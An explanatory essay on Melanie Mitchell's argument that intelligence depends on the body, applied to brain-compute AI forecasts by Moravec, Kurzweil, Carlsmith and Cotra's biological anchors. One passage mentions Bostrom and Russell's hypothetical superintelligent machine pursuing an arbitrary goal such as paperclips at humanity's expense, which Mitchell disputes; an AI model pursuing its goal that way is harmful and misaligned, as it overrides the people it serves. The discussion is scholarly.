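# Mitchell's "intelligence is all in the brain" fallacy and AI forecasts based on the brain's computing power

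## Mitchell's fourth fallacy and the argument it contains

"Intelligence is all in the brain" is the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's name for an assumption she finds behind many overconfident predictions about artificial intelligence (AI). The assumption is that thinking happens entirely in the brain, so a machine with the brain's computing capacity and suitable software would think as well as a person. Mitchell calls it a fallacy because, in her view, human intelligence also depends on the body. Her objection bears most directly on brain-compute forecasts, which use an estimate of the human brain's computing power to predict when human-level AI (AI that performs the full range of human cognitive tasks about as well as people do) will arrive. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made classic forecasts of this kind, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making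 organisation Open Philanthropy, later made a more elaborate one.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes four fallacies to explain a pattern in the history of AI, and the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain is the last of them. In an "AI spring", researchers announce a breakthrough, predict rapid progress and attract funding. Then progress stalls, funding falls and an "AI winter" begins. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do; the first winter came in the 1970s. Another began in the late 1980s, and when Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" in her job applications. She thinks the cycle repeats partly because researchers understand so little about intelligence.

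The first fallacy Mitchell describes is to treat success at a narrow task, such as chess, as a step along a continuum towards general intelligence. The second is to assume that tasks people find easy will be easy for machines. The third is to describe programs with words like "read" and "understand" and then take those words literally.

### The text of the fourth fallacy

Mitchell begins with the information-processing model, which psychologists took up in the mid-twentieth century. It treats the mind as a computer that takes in, stores, processes and puts out information. On this model, the body serves only for input (perception) and output (behaviour), so cognition happens in the brain alone and could in theory go on without the rest of the body. Mitchell mentions mind uploading, the idea that people will one day transfer their minds to computers, as an extreme consequence.

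Newell and Simon gave AI its own version of the model in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They defined a "physical symbol system" as a machine that contains expressions built from symbols, which are physical patterns, and that can create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An ordinary programmable computer comes very close to meeting this definition. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "necessary" they meant that analysis will show anything with general intelligence, including a person, to be a physical symbol system. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised further to become generally intelligent. The sufficiency claim has the same form as the reasoning behind a brain-compute forecast, with size in place of hardware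 and organisation in place of software.

Mitchell takes the hypothesis to mean that a digital computer can reach general intelligence without any non-symbolic processes of brain or body. That is a fair reading, although Newell and Simon pictured a machine connected to the world. By their definition, an expression stands for an object only if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on it. They also called the hypothesis empirical and accepted that it could be false.

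Mitchell thinks the criticism also applies to neural networks, the brain-inspired programs that learn from data and have largely displaced the symbolic approach. The people who build them generally assume that intelligence arises from the structure and dynamics of the brain alone. She likens the networks to the philosophers' brain in a vat because they passively take in data and put out instructions, with no body through which to act on the world. She makes only a small exception for robots and self-driving cars, because their physical interactions were still quite limited in 2021.

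Mitchell writes that the assumption that intelligence is all in the brain has led people to speculate that human-level AI simply needs machines on the scale of the brain's "computing capacity" and then the appropriate "software". Her example is an estimate by Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". That is a million billion arithmetic operations, such as additions or multiplications, per second. Mitchell quotes the whole sentence, including the condition about software, and adds, "No body needed!"

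Carlsmith's figure is for running computation, the operations per second needed to operate a finished AI system. Training computation is the total number of operations needed to produce the system by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit large amounts of data. In an example from Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), one image-recognition network uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, while its training took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. Mitchell does not distinguish between the two, but the difference matters for her objection because a system might need a body while it learns, while it thinks, or both.

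Her other example is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, which she takes from a 2017 textbook. Hinton said that a network would probably need resources on the human scale to understand documents as well as people do. The brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks of the time had billions, so they were "a few orders of magnitude off" (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten), but he was "sure the hardware people will fix that". This comparison is looser than Carlsmith's because it counts connections, not operations. Hinton has since moved away from it. In a later interview with the journalist Scott Pelley, which Digital Scholarship excerpted, he said that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more than any person does. On that view, a machine need not match the brain's size.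 But Hinton is still comparing a network with a brain, so Mitchell's complaint would apply unchanged.

Mitchell cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at MIT, against Carlsmith and Hinton. In *The Cul-de-Sac of the Computational Metaphor*, Brooks (2019) blamed Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the power of computer chips, for keeping researchers in a dead end. "Moore's law just kept feeding us", he said, and everyone took this for progress. The quotation makes his support for Mitchell seem more straightforward than it is. He was criticizing the habit of describing brains as computers, and he proposed control theory and resonance as other ways to describe some of what nervous systems do. He did not claim that intelligence needs a body. He called himself a materialist reductionist and agreed with the founding conjecture of AI, that a precise enough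 description of any feature of intelligence would allow a machine to simulate it. But he doubted the further assumption that this machine could be a digital computer.

Mitchell bases her positive case on embodied cognition, a family of theories on which thinking depends on the body, perception, action and emotion as well as the brain. She cites neuroscientific research suggesting that the brain structures behind cognition are richly linked to those behind sensation and movement, and that abstract thinking exploits "maps" in the brain that originally serve the body. She also cites findings from psychology and linguistics that many abstract concepts, perhaps all, have a basis in physical experience, which shows in everyday metaphors. She quotes the neuroscientist Don Tucker: "There are no brain parts for disembodied cognition." Much of this evidence concerns how the brain is wired and how people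 talk. It is evidence against the view that reasoning is a separate module, but someone could accept all of it and still hold that the brain does all the thinking.

AI researchers often aim at a "pure intelligence" free of emotion, bias and bodily needs. In the last step of her argument, Mitchell doubts that such a thing can exist. She writes that human intelligence seems to be a strongly integrated system whose attributes include emotions, desires, a sense of selfhood and autonomy, and common sense, and "it's not at all clear that these attributes can be separated." She uses this to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagine a superintelligent machine that pursues an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, at humanity's expense. She answers that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a pure rationality separable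 from the emotions and cultural biases that shape people's goals.

### Whom Mitchell criticises

Mitchell quotes only Carlsmith and Hinton as examples of the hardware argument, and her slides for a talk, also titled *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, have the same two quotations under the fourth fallacy. Moravec appears in the paper only under the second fallacy, where Mitchell cites in support his paradox that adult performance on intelligence tests is easier to give a computer than a one-year-old's perception and mobility. The text doesn't name Kurzweil, but the reference for its sentence on mind uploading is a 2013 *Daily Mail* story about a "Google expert". *We'll be uploading our minds to computers by 2045*, a version of the story in Sri Lanka's Sunday Times, identifies the expert as Kurzweil. Cotra does not appear in the paper. Applying the objection to Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware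 forecasts, or to Cotra's report, therefore extends it beyond what Mitchell wrote.

Mitchell acknowledges that the people she criticises ask for "appropriate" software as well as hardware, but she charges them with leaving out the body. How serious that omission is depends on what "software" covers. Carlsmith uses the word for trained systems as well as hand-written programs. If training can supply everything that a person learns through a body, a forecaster who says "given the right software" has already allowed for part of what Mitchell finds missing, though without saying how hard that part would be to get.

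### The argument in premises

Mitchell writes in continuous prose and does not number her steps. Her argument against the forecasts can take this form:

1. Forecasters assume that computation on the brain's scale, together with suitable software, is enough for human-level AI.
2. Human intelligence depends on the body, on emotion and on social life.
3. What human intelligence depends on, machine intelligence depends on too.

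Therefore the forecasts lack support.

Premise 1 fits Carlsmith's view well. He opens the full report by granting that sufficiently powerful computers can in principle perform any cognitive task that the human brain can, then asks how powerful they would have to be. But he does not infer from this that such AI is near. Nearly all of Mitchell's evidence concerns premise 2.

She never states premise 3, but her conclusion does not follow without something like it. Facts about human intelligence are relevant to machines only if machines have to become intelligent in something like the way humans do. The paper comes closest to defending this premise in a footnote, where she responds to people who ask why machines need humanlike cognition at all. She argues that if machines are to work with people in the human world, they will need the same basic knowledge about the world that human thinking rests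 on. This is more persuasive for a household robot than for a program that proves theorems. It also leaves open whether a machine could acquire that knowledge without a body.

In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 036*, Rutt accepts that emotion is indispensable to human general intelligence and asks Mitchell how much like a human an AI has to be. She answers that machines that deal with people, such as self-driving cars, need a deep understanding of human motives and emotions. She does not know whether a machine with nothing like emotion could have that understanding, and calls the matter debatable.

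Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) came closer to defending the premise in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a report on a workshop held in March 2021. They describe a talk in which Mitchell added a fifth fallacy, the belief that one can characterise intelligence "purely", without regard to the limitations, biases and goals of any particular kind of agent. Human learning relies on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on cooperation. They write that it would be too hasty to treat these as quirks of human design, since any generally intelligent system may need them to some degree. This argument about the burden of proof leaves premise 3 possible but gives little positive reason to believe it.

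A weaker premise would be enough for the conclusion. If nobody knows whether a machine can do without a body, emotions and a social life, a forecaster who assumes it can has left a gap in the support for the forecast. The weaker premise also fits Mitchell's position better, because she told Rutt that she thinks intelligent machines are very possible and only harder to build than people expect. She would need the full premise 3 to conclude that the forecasts are false and not just poorly supported.

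### Four readings of "depends on the body"

Mitchell's slides leave open how embodied intelligence needs to be. Premise 2 could refer to at least four kinds of dependence, so it is unclear until one specifies which.

- *The body does extra computation.* Brooks describes a flatworm that, after surgeons remove its brain of 2,000 neurons, goes on living and can still walk, though badly. If something similar held for human thinking, an estimate based on the brain alone would be too low, and a forecaster could correct it by adding operations. Mitchell does not press this reading.

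- *The body supplies the experience needed to learn.* A child finds out what "heavy" means by lifting things. Millhouse and colleagues put the fourth fallacy largely in these terms: the mistake is to believe that machine learning can extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world. They add that nothing over and above the brain is responsible for intelligence. On this reading the difficulty lies in training, and the running computation of a finished system could stay as it was.

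- *The body is part of thinking itself.* Someone who adds on her fingers does part of the sum with her hands. Mitchell leans this way when she quotes the psychologist Rebecca Fincher-Kiefer, for whom brain and body "work together to have cognition", and on the podcast she mentions the still broader idea that people's tools and devices are extensions of their intelligence. A count of the brain's operations would then measure only a portion of the process.

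- *The components of human intelligence cannot be separated.* Rutt recalls a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio, an intelligent man or woman whose brain damage had destroyed the emotions and who could no longer decide what to have for breakfast. This is the reading behind Mitchell's remarks on pure intelligence, and it is less about the body than about whether engineers could build the reasoning without the rest. A machine might have no limbs and still meet the demand, if it had something that did the work of emotion.

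## Hardware as powerful as a brain: Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith

Mitchell's first premise is that forecasters believe brain-scale computation, with suitable software, is enough for human-level AI. Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith each estimated how much computation that is, and their preferred figures lie within a factor of about a hundred of one another. But Moravec and Kurzweil wanted to predict dates, while Carlsmith wanted to know how much computing power would be enough.

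### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec built robots that steered by camera, so he knew roughly how much computing it took to pick out an edge or a movement in an image. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) used this to estimate the computing power of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and then scaled the estimate up to the whole brain.

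The retina sends its output along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals differences in light across one small patch of the image, or changes there over time. Moravec therefore counted a million edge and motion detections per image, at about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection. The rest is multiplication:

- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
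- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000, the ratio of the brain's volume to the retina's = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's figure is the computing power that efficient programs would need to do the brain's work. Simulating the brain's cells would take more. The figure allows 1,000 instructions per second for each of 100 billion neurons, which is too few to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. Moravec had in mind programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

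Moravec's step from retina to brain is weak. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) and other readers questioned the paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, and Moravec replied. One of these readers, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, objected that the retina is a flat, highly optimised structure, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computing. He preferred to scale by number of neurons, and the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but scaling by neurons actually lowers the estimate, because the multiplier is smaller than Moravec's. Sandberg's separate count of signals between columns of cortical cells did give a higher estimate, 10¹⁰ MIPS. Moravec conceded that the retina is untypical but defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution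 can make two small neurons as easily as one twice the size.

Carlsmith later scaled Moravec's retina figure by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use in turn, and got estimates from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second for the brain. Even the retina's weight is uncertain. Moravec put it at 0.02 grams and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar at 0.4 grams. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates movement and adapts to changes in lighting.

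Moravec checked his estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the chess work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for a whole brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the closeness of their chess match consistent with the estimate. But he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, he could have assumed an efficiency of one three-hundredth, so the check is weak.

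The most powerful supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the target. Moravec did not expect anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on a machine to do what one person could do, so he estimated when the same power would cost about $1,000. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every year, and at that rate "computers suitable for humanlike robots" would appear in the 2020s.

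### Computer power as the "pacing factor"

Besides forecasting hardware, Moravec claimed that AI tends to improve as fast as its researchers get faster machines. In *Power and Presence*, a summary of a chapter from his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) blamed a long stall in AI on a lack of computing power. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became far cheaper, but the money for each AI project shrank just as fast, as projects moved from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. So AI programs had about 1 MIPS throughout those decades, which Moravec compared to an insect's brain. By 1997 they had over 100 MIPS, and machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

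His own adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, disagreed. McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Hanson pointed out a selection effect in Moravec's evidence. Many AI researchers had avoided the fields that had kept pace with hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, because they thought processing power was the limit there. They had instead chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. If they were right, faster machines would not have helped them much. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the knowledge would accumulate as fast as hardware improved. Moravec then gave his most careful statement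 of the view: "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI."

Moravec allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion (10¹⁴) operations per second, his estimate for the brain. So he did not believe that this much hardware would produce AI by itself, but he expected software to keep up if the hardware arrived gradually and many people worked on it meanwhile. His main reason was that evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", counting the failures. Engineers had already repeated much of evolution's progress, so he expected a feasible amount of trial and error to achieve the rest.

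He also turned the intuition into a small model. In year 1, a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer. Power per dollar doubles every year, and full AI needs 10⁸ MIPS. The computers must become a million times faster, which takes about twenty doublings, so AI arrives in year 20. Firing half the researchers and spending the savings on faster computers could bring that forward to year 19, provided that the other 500 make all the necessary discoveries. With only ten researchers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then. Hanson replied that a complete model would need to include the number of trials required and the cost of each. Moravec's model includes neither. In it, AI arrives as soon as the hardware is affordable because he assumed that the discoveries would be finished by then.

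### Which date did he predict?

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) reviewed the dates he had given over the years. In 1974 he estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹² operations per second and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could match it in about ten years by connecting a million microprocessors. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for a powerful enough supercomputer in about twenty years. For his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he did the first version of the retina calculation, scaled it by neuron count and got 10¹³ operations per second. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴.

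The dispute is mostly about *Mind Children*, where Moravec wrote that, if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would have the power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Some readers treat 2010 as his forecast for human-level AI, which would make the forecast clearly wrong. Others cite his phrase "human equivalence in 40 years", which gives 2028. The predictions for 2010 and 2030 are about hardware, and the 2010 reading is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person.

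The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the hardware forecast "remarkably accurate" and gives roughly 2040 as Moravec's date for human-level AI. That date is compatible with the 1998 paper, in which cheap hardware comes in the 2020s and humanlike robots become possible before mid-century. It is harder to reconcile with the small model, in which both arrive in the same year. It seems fairest to judge Moravec as having predicted the hardware for the 2020s and human-level machines for some time between then and 2040.

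### A roboticist's view of the body

Mitchell's comment on Carlsmith, "No body needed!", would fit Moravec poorly, because his forecast was for robots. Moravec's paradox, which Mitchell cites, is that a computer can match an adult's reasoning more easily than a small child's perception and movement. He attributes this to evolution, which has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do them well without noticing the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are slow at it.

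Moravec estimated that a person does general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS, and that the whole brain is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. A 1-MIPS computer therefore does arithmetic at least a million times faster than a person, yet a vision program on the same machine can do little more than track a white line. He estimated that following a road takes about 100 MIPS and finding objects in clutter about 10,000.

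Moravec thought that McCarthy, Newell and Simon had made "a giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by skimming off the conscious surface of thought. He wanted to build robots in stages that paralleled the evolution of the brain, starting with perception and movement. Much of this agrees with Mitchell, but it is less clear that he thought a body *necessary*. Gwern's questions for him include both the possibility that embodiment was essential and the possibility that robotics was only the practical route. Moravec told Hanson that an ordinary computer can leave the hard parts of a problem to its user, such as getting data from the physical world, but a robot cannot, so a robotics industry would have a commercial reason to solve them. This supports the second possibility, because an argument about incentives leaves room for other routes. Language models have since learned to write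 and program from text, ahead of comparable physical skill in robots, whereas he had planned for perception and movement to come first.

### Kurzweil's figures and dates

Kurzweil also scaled up from parts of the brain that engineers had imitated. The endnotes that Open Philanthropy published with Carlsmith's report quote Kurzweil's derivations from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). One starts with the engineer Lloyd Watts's estimate that locating a sound as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second. The brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by a thousand and got 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Another starts with a simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement. The simulation needed about 10⁸ calculations per second, or 10⁴ per neuron, which comes to 10¹⁵ for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons.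 Kurzweil concluded that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second would probably be enough to match the function of every brain region.

His higher figure is for a simulation detailed enough to preserve an individual's personality. He assumed 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, each able to act about every five milliseconds, which gives about 10¹⁶ events per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per event for the complicated interactions inside neurons, for a total of 10¹⁹ calculations per second. He called this an upper bound, but others have gone higher. The philosopher Paul Thagard argued in 2002 that the total is about 10²³ if every protein in the brain counts as a small processor. On his account, that would put the hardware much further away than Kurzweil and Moravec supposed.

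For more than two decades, Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and he repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He based the date on expected progress in software as well as hardware. The third chapter of his 2005 book covers computing power, and the fourth covers software, which he expects to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scientists would scan the brain in growing detail, work out what each region does and write programs that do the same. He used the models of hearing and of the cerebellum both as a basis for his hardware estimate and as early evidence that this method works.

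Those examples also matter for Mitchell's objection. Kurzweil extrapolated from hearing and movement, and Moravec from sight. Both counted the computation that the brain does for the body but left out anything that the body itself contributes.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods. He most trusts the mechanistic method, which counts signals between neurons. The shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* summarizes the calculation. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections at which one neuron influences another, and Carlsmith thinks a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through synapses per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal's effect gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thinks this range probably also covers learning and the brain's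 other forms of signalling, though he is much less sure about learning.

Moravec and Kurzweil used the functional method, which scales up from a part of the brain that machines can imitate. Carlsmith gives it less weight. Recent neural-network models of the retina imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, far above Moravec's figure, but he suspects these networks do more computing than the task requires. The limit method starts from the brain's power use, about 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so a computer running on 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ standard FLOP/s. This is not a strict ceiling for the brain, which need not erase bits as a computer does. The communication method infers computing power from how fast information moves around the brain, and Carlsmith mentions it mainly to encourage further work.

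Carlsmith's central figure is the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Mitchell quotes. He claims only that this is probably enough to match the brain, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%. He compares the problem to looking at an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, that many will do, but a better engineer might manage with fewer. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a later online essay, starts from his mechanistic method and argues for modestly lower figures.

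He says explicitly that none of this implies human-level AI "anytime soon". The difficulty of the software and the cost of training are obstacles, and computers also need enough memory and fast enough data transfer to make use of their speed. He writes that once the operations are available, we know superintelligent aliens could build the system with them, but we learn very little about when humans will.

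### What Carlsmith says about the body

Carlsmith briefly addresses the body, though Mitchell's quotation could suggest that he overlooked it. He writes that many tasks require more than a brain, and may need "something like a body" or depend on information-processing outside the brain. In those cases he estimates only the computation that would replace the brain's share.

Carlsmith says in an endnote that he has not engaged in depth with the literature on embodiment, but he lists what he takes to be its main points. The brain's computations are adapted to a particular body and environment. The body's shape can itself contribute to control, perception and computation, and the body helps to coordinate thought with action. Advanced AI may also have to learn by engaging with complex environments in real time, perhaps through robots, as the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggested to him. Carlsmith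 accepts that all of this "may well be true" but says that it does not undermine the basis of his estimate. He disagrees with any claim that a system without a body cannot, even in principle, solve software problems, compete in mathematics competitions or review scientific papers.

This defence of the estimate works, because a figure for the brain's share can be right even if the body has a share too. But it limits what a forecaster can do with the figure. If some of the work happens outside the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for only part of the task, and if a system has to learn through a body, the figure does not include what that learning requires. Carlsmith's three example tasks also favour his case, because they all consist of reading and writing. AI systems without bodies now do work of all three kinds, which supports him on those tasks but leaves open whether the estimate is enough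 for tasks that need hands.

### Enough hardware and enough for human-level AI

None of the three treats hardware as sufficient on its own. Carlsmith makes no forecast, while Moravec and Kurzweil each make one and argue that the software will follow. Mitchell's objection to them should therefore be directed at those arguments about software.

Moravec's argument from evolution is more vulnerable to Mitchell's objection than he seems to have noticed. Each of his 10¹⁸ survival experiments was the life of an animal with a body, and the physical world determined whether it succeeded. Engineers can repeat the process efficiently only if they have a substitute for that world or robots that can act in it. Moravec planned on robots, but a forecaster who uses his dates and leaves out the robots needs another source of trial and error.

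Kurzweil's plan depends on understanding what the brain's circuits do, and Carlsmith gives a discouraging example. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. This is a software problem, whether or not the body matters to intelligence. AI developers have largely avoided it by training networks on data without first working out how the brain performs the same tasks.

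Hardware this powerful now exists. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, Nvidia's $10,000 V100 chip could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could do 4 × 10¹⁷. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does just under 10¹⁵ in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, so one chip roughly meets his central estimate. The largest AI data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips at least as fast. Moravec's price target has also been met, if one instruction counts as one FLOP. In 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card with about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $2,000, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. But Moravec also expected a megabyte of memory for every MIPS, and the card has about 3,000 times too little.

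In 2020, Fugaku exceeded all three men's central estimates of the brain's computing power, but that year's AI was far from human level. Brain-scale hardware was not enough by itself, as all three had said. This does not show that AI also needed a body, because the programs of 2020 had also had much less training than today's, and a count of the brain's operations per second leaves out the computation needed for training.

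## Computation needed for training: Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a system on the scale of the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked only when people could afford to run one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats her report as the next stage of the method they pioneered. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra pictured the economy growing ten times faster, so that a transformative system trained in 2020 would have doubled the economy by about 2024.

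Estimating the computation needed for training accounts for the work of finding the software, which Moravec's model left out. A neural network's behavior depends on its parameters, numbers that a learning algorithm adjusts as the network processes a huge number of examples. Finding the software therefore becomes largely a matter of computation, which Cotra could estimate in FLOP.

### The cost of a training run

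Cotra gave most weight to the possibility that transformative AI would be a much larger version of the neural networks of 2020. To estimate the cost of training one, she multiplied three quantities:

*training computation = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples*

The first quantity starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Cotra raised it to 10¹⁶ because she expected 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain's. The seconds are "subjective", meaning that they measure experience at a person's pace, however fast the hardware runs.

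The number of training examples needed depends on the size of the network. Cotra expected a network that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second to have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Extrapolating from smaller networks, she estimated that the number of examples grows with the number of parameters to the power of about 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs roughly six times as many examples.

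Cotra was least sure about the seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon length. This is how much experience it takes to tell which of two slightly different networks is better at the task. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, so its horizon is about a second. A network carrying out a research project might get no feedback for months. She found any horizon from one second to several years plausible.

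Cotra's main reason to expect a long horizon was that machines learn slowly. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 subjective years, while people reach a professional level in a few years. She doubted that anyone would soon write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person. Developers might instead have to train a network to be a good learner, and each training example would then be a complete attempt to master a new skill. She considered a network that learns new video games as fast as people do and is between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size. Training it on about 65 billion games, for an hour each at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices.

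### Six anchors and a remainder

Cotra calls her starting points "biological anchors" because each uses a quantity from biology to estimate the computation needed for training. She weights each anchor by her probability that it is roughly right, given the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
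| Neural network, short horizon | About half a minute per example | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, with years per example | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | About nine hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | About a year per example | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
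| None of these | More than the evolution anchor implies | no estimate | 10% |

A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs only 10²⁴ FLOP in a billion seconds, about ten times what AlphaStar's training took. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand because machines need far more experience than people do. For example, GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, processed as much text as a person could read in about a hundred lifetimes. She then ruled out the lowest values, reasoning that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built transformative AI. This raised the median estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP.

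The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, so training would involve far fewer parameters, although each would take years of experience to test. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design anything so compact.

To estimate the computation done over evolution, she multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²¹ animals alive at a time, each computing about as much as a roundworm, 10⁴ FLOP/s. She thought there was a 10% chance that even this total would be too low, and could see a case for 25%. If it was too low, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

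### From a requirement to a date

Cotra used three trends to turn the requirement into a date. She expected the computation that a dollar buys to double about every two and a half years, starting from 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and better algorithms to halve the requirement every two to three and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to rise until it reached 1% of the leading economy's GDP.

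In 2020 the median medium-horizon training run would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, thousands of times the world's annual output. If better algorithms halve the computation required every three years, the cost falls to about $70 billion by 2050, within the limit on spending. The full model repeats this calculation for a range of requirements and adds up the probabilities.

Cotra's best guess was that the computation had about an 8% chance of being affordable by 2030 and about a 46% chance by 2050. The probability therefore passes 10% in about 2031 and 50% in about 2052. Hadshar confirms the 2050 figure in a comparison for the Forecasting Research Institute. Karnofsky's summary for general readers, *Forecasting transformative AI*, gives less precise but compatible figures of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. The dates are for when someone could afford the training run, which Cotra used as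 a stand-in for when transformative AI would arrive.

Two years later she moved her median to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) noted in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. She explained the change in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had come to think that an AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough, because it would quickly produce the rest. That work might not require the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a short horizon became more plausible. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

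### Where a body could enter the model

Cotra's formula has no term for a body. If Mitchell is right that intelligence depends on one, the cost could appear in several places.

The horizon length matters because actions in the physical and social world can take a long time to show their consequences. In Cotra's most vivid example of long-horizon training, many copies of an AI compete and cooperate in rich simulated worlds for years of subjective time. She hoped this would recreate the pressures that made humans intelligent, including other people and a complicated physical environment. These pressures are close to what Mitchell says the forecasters leave out, and Cotra's higher anchors include an estimate of the computation needed to recreate them. But the world has to be simulated, because Cotra expected a long-horizon network to run at thousands of steps per second, and no robot can move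 that much faster than a person. At slower speeds, training would take too long.

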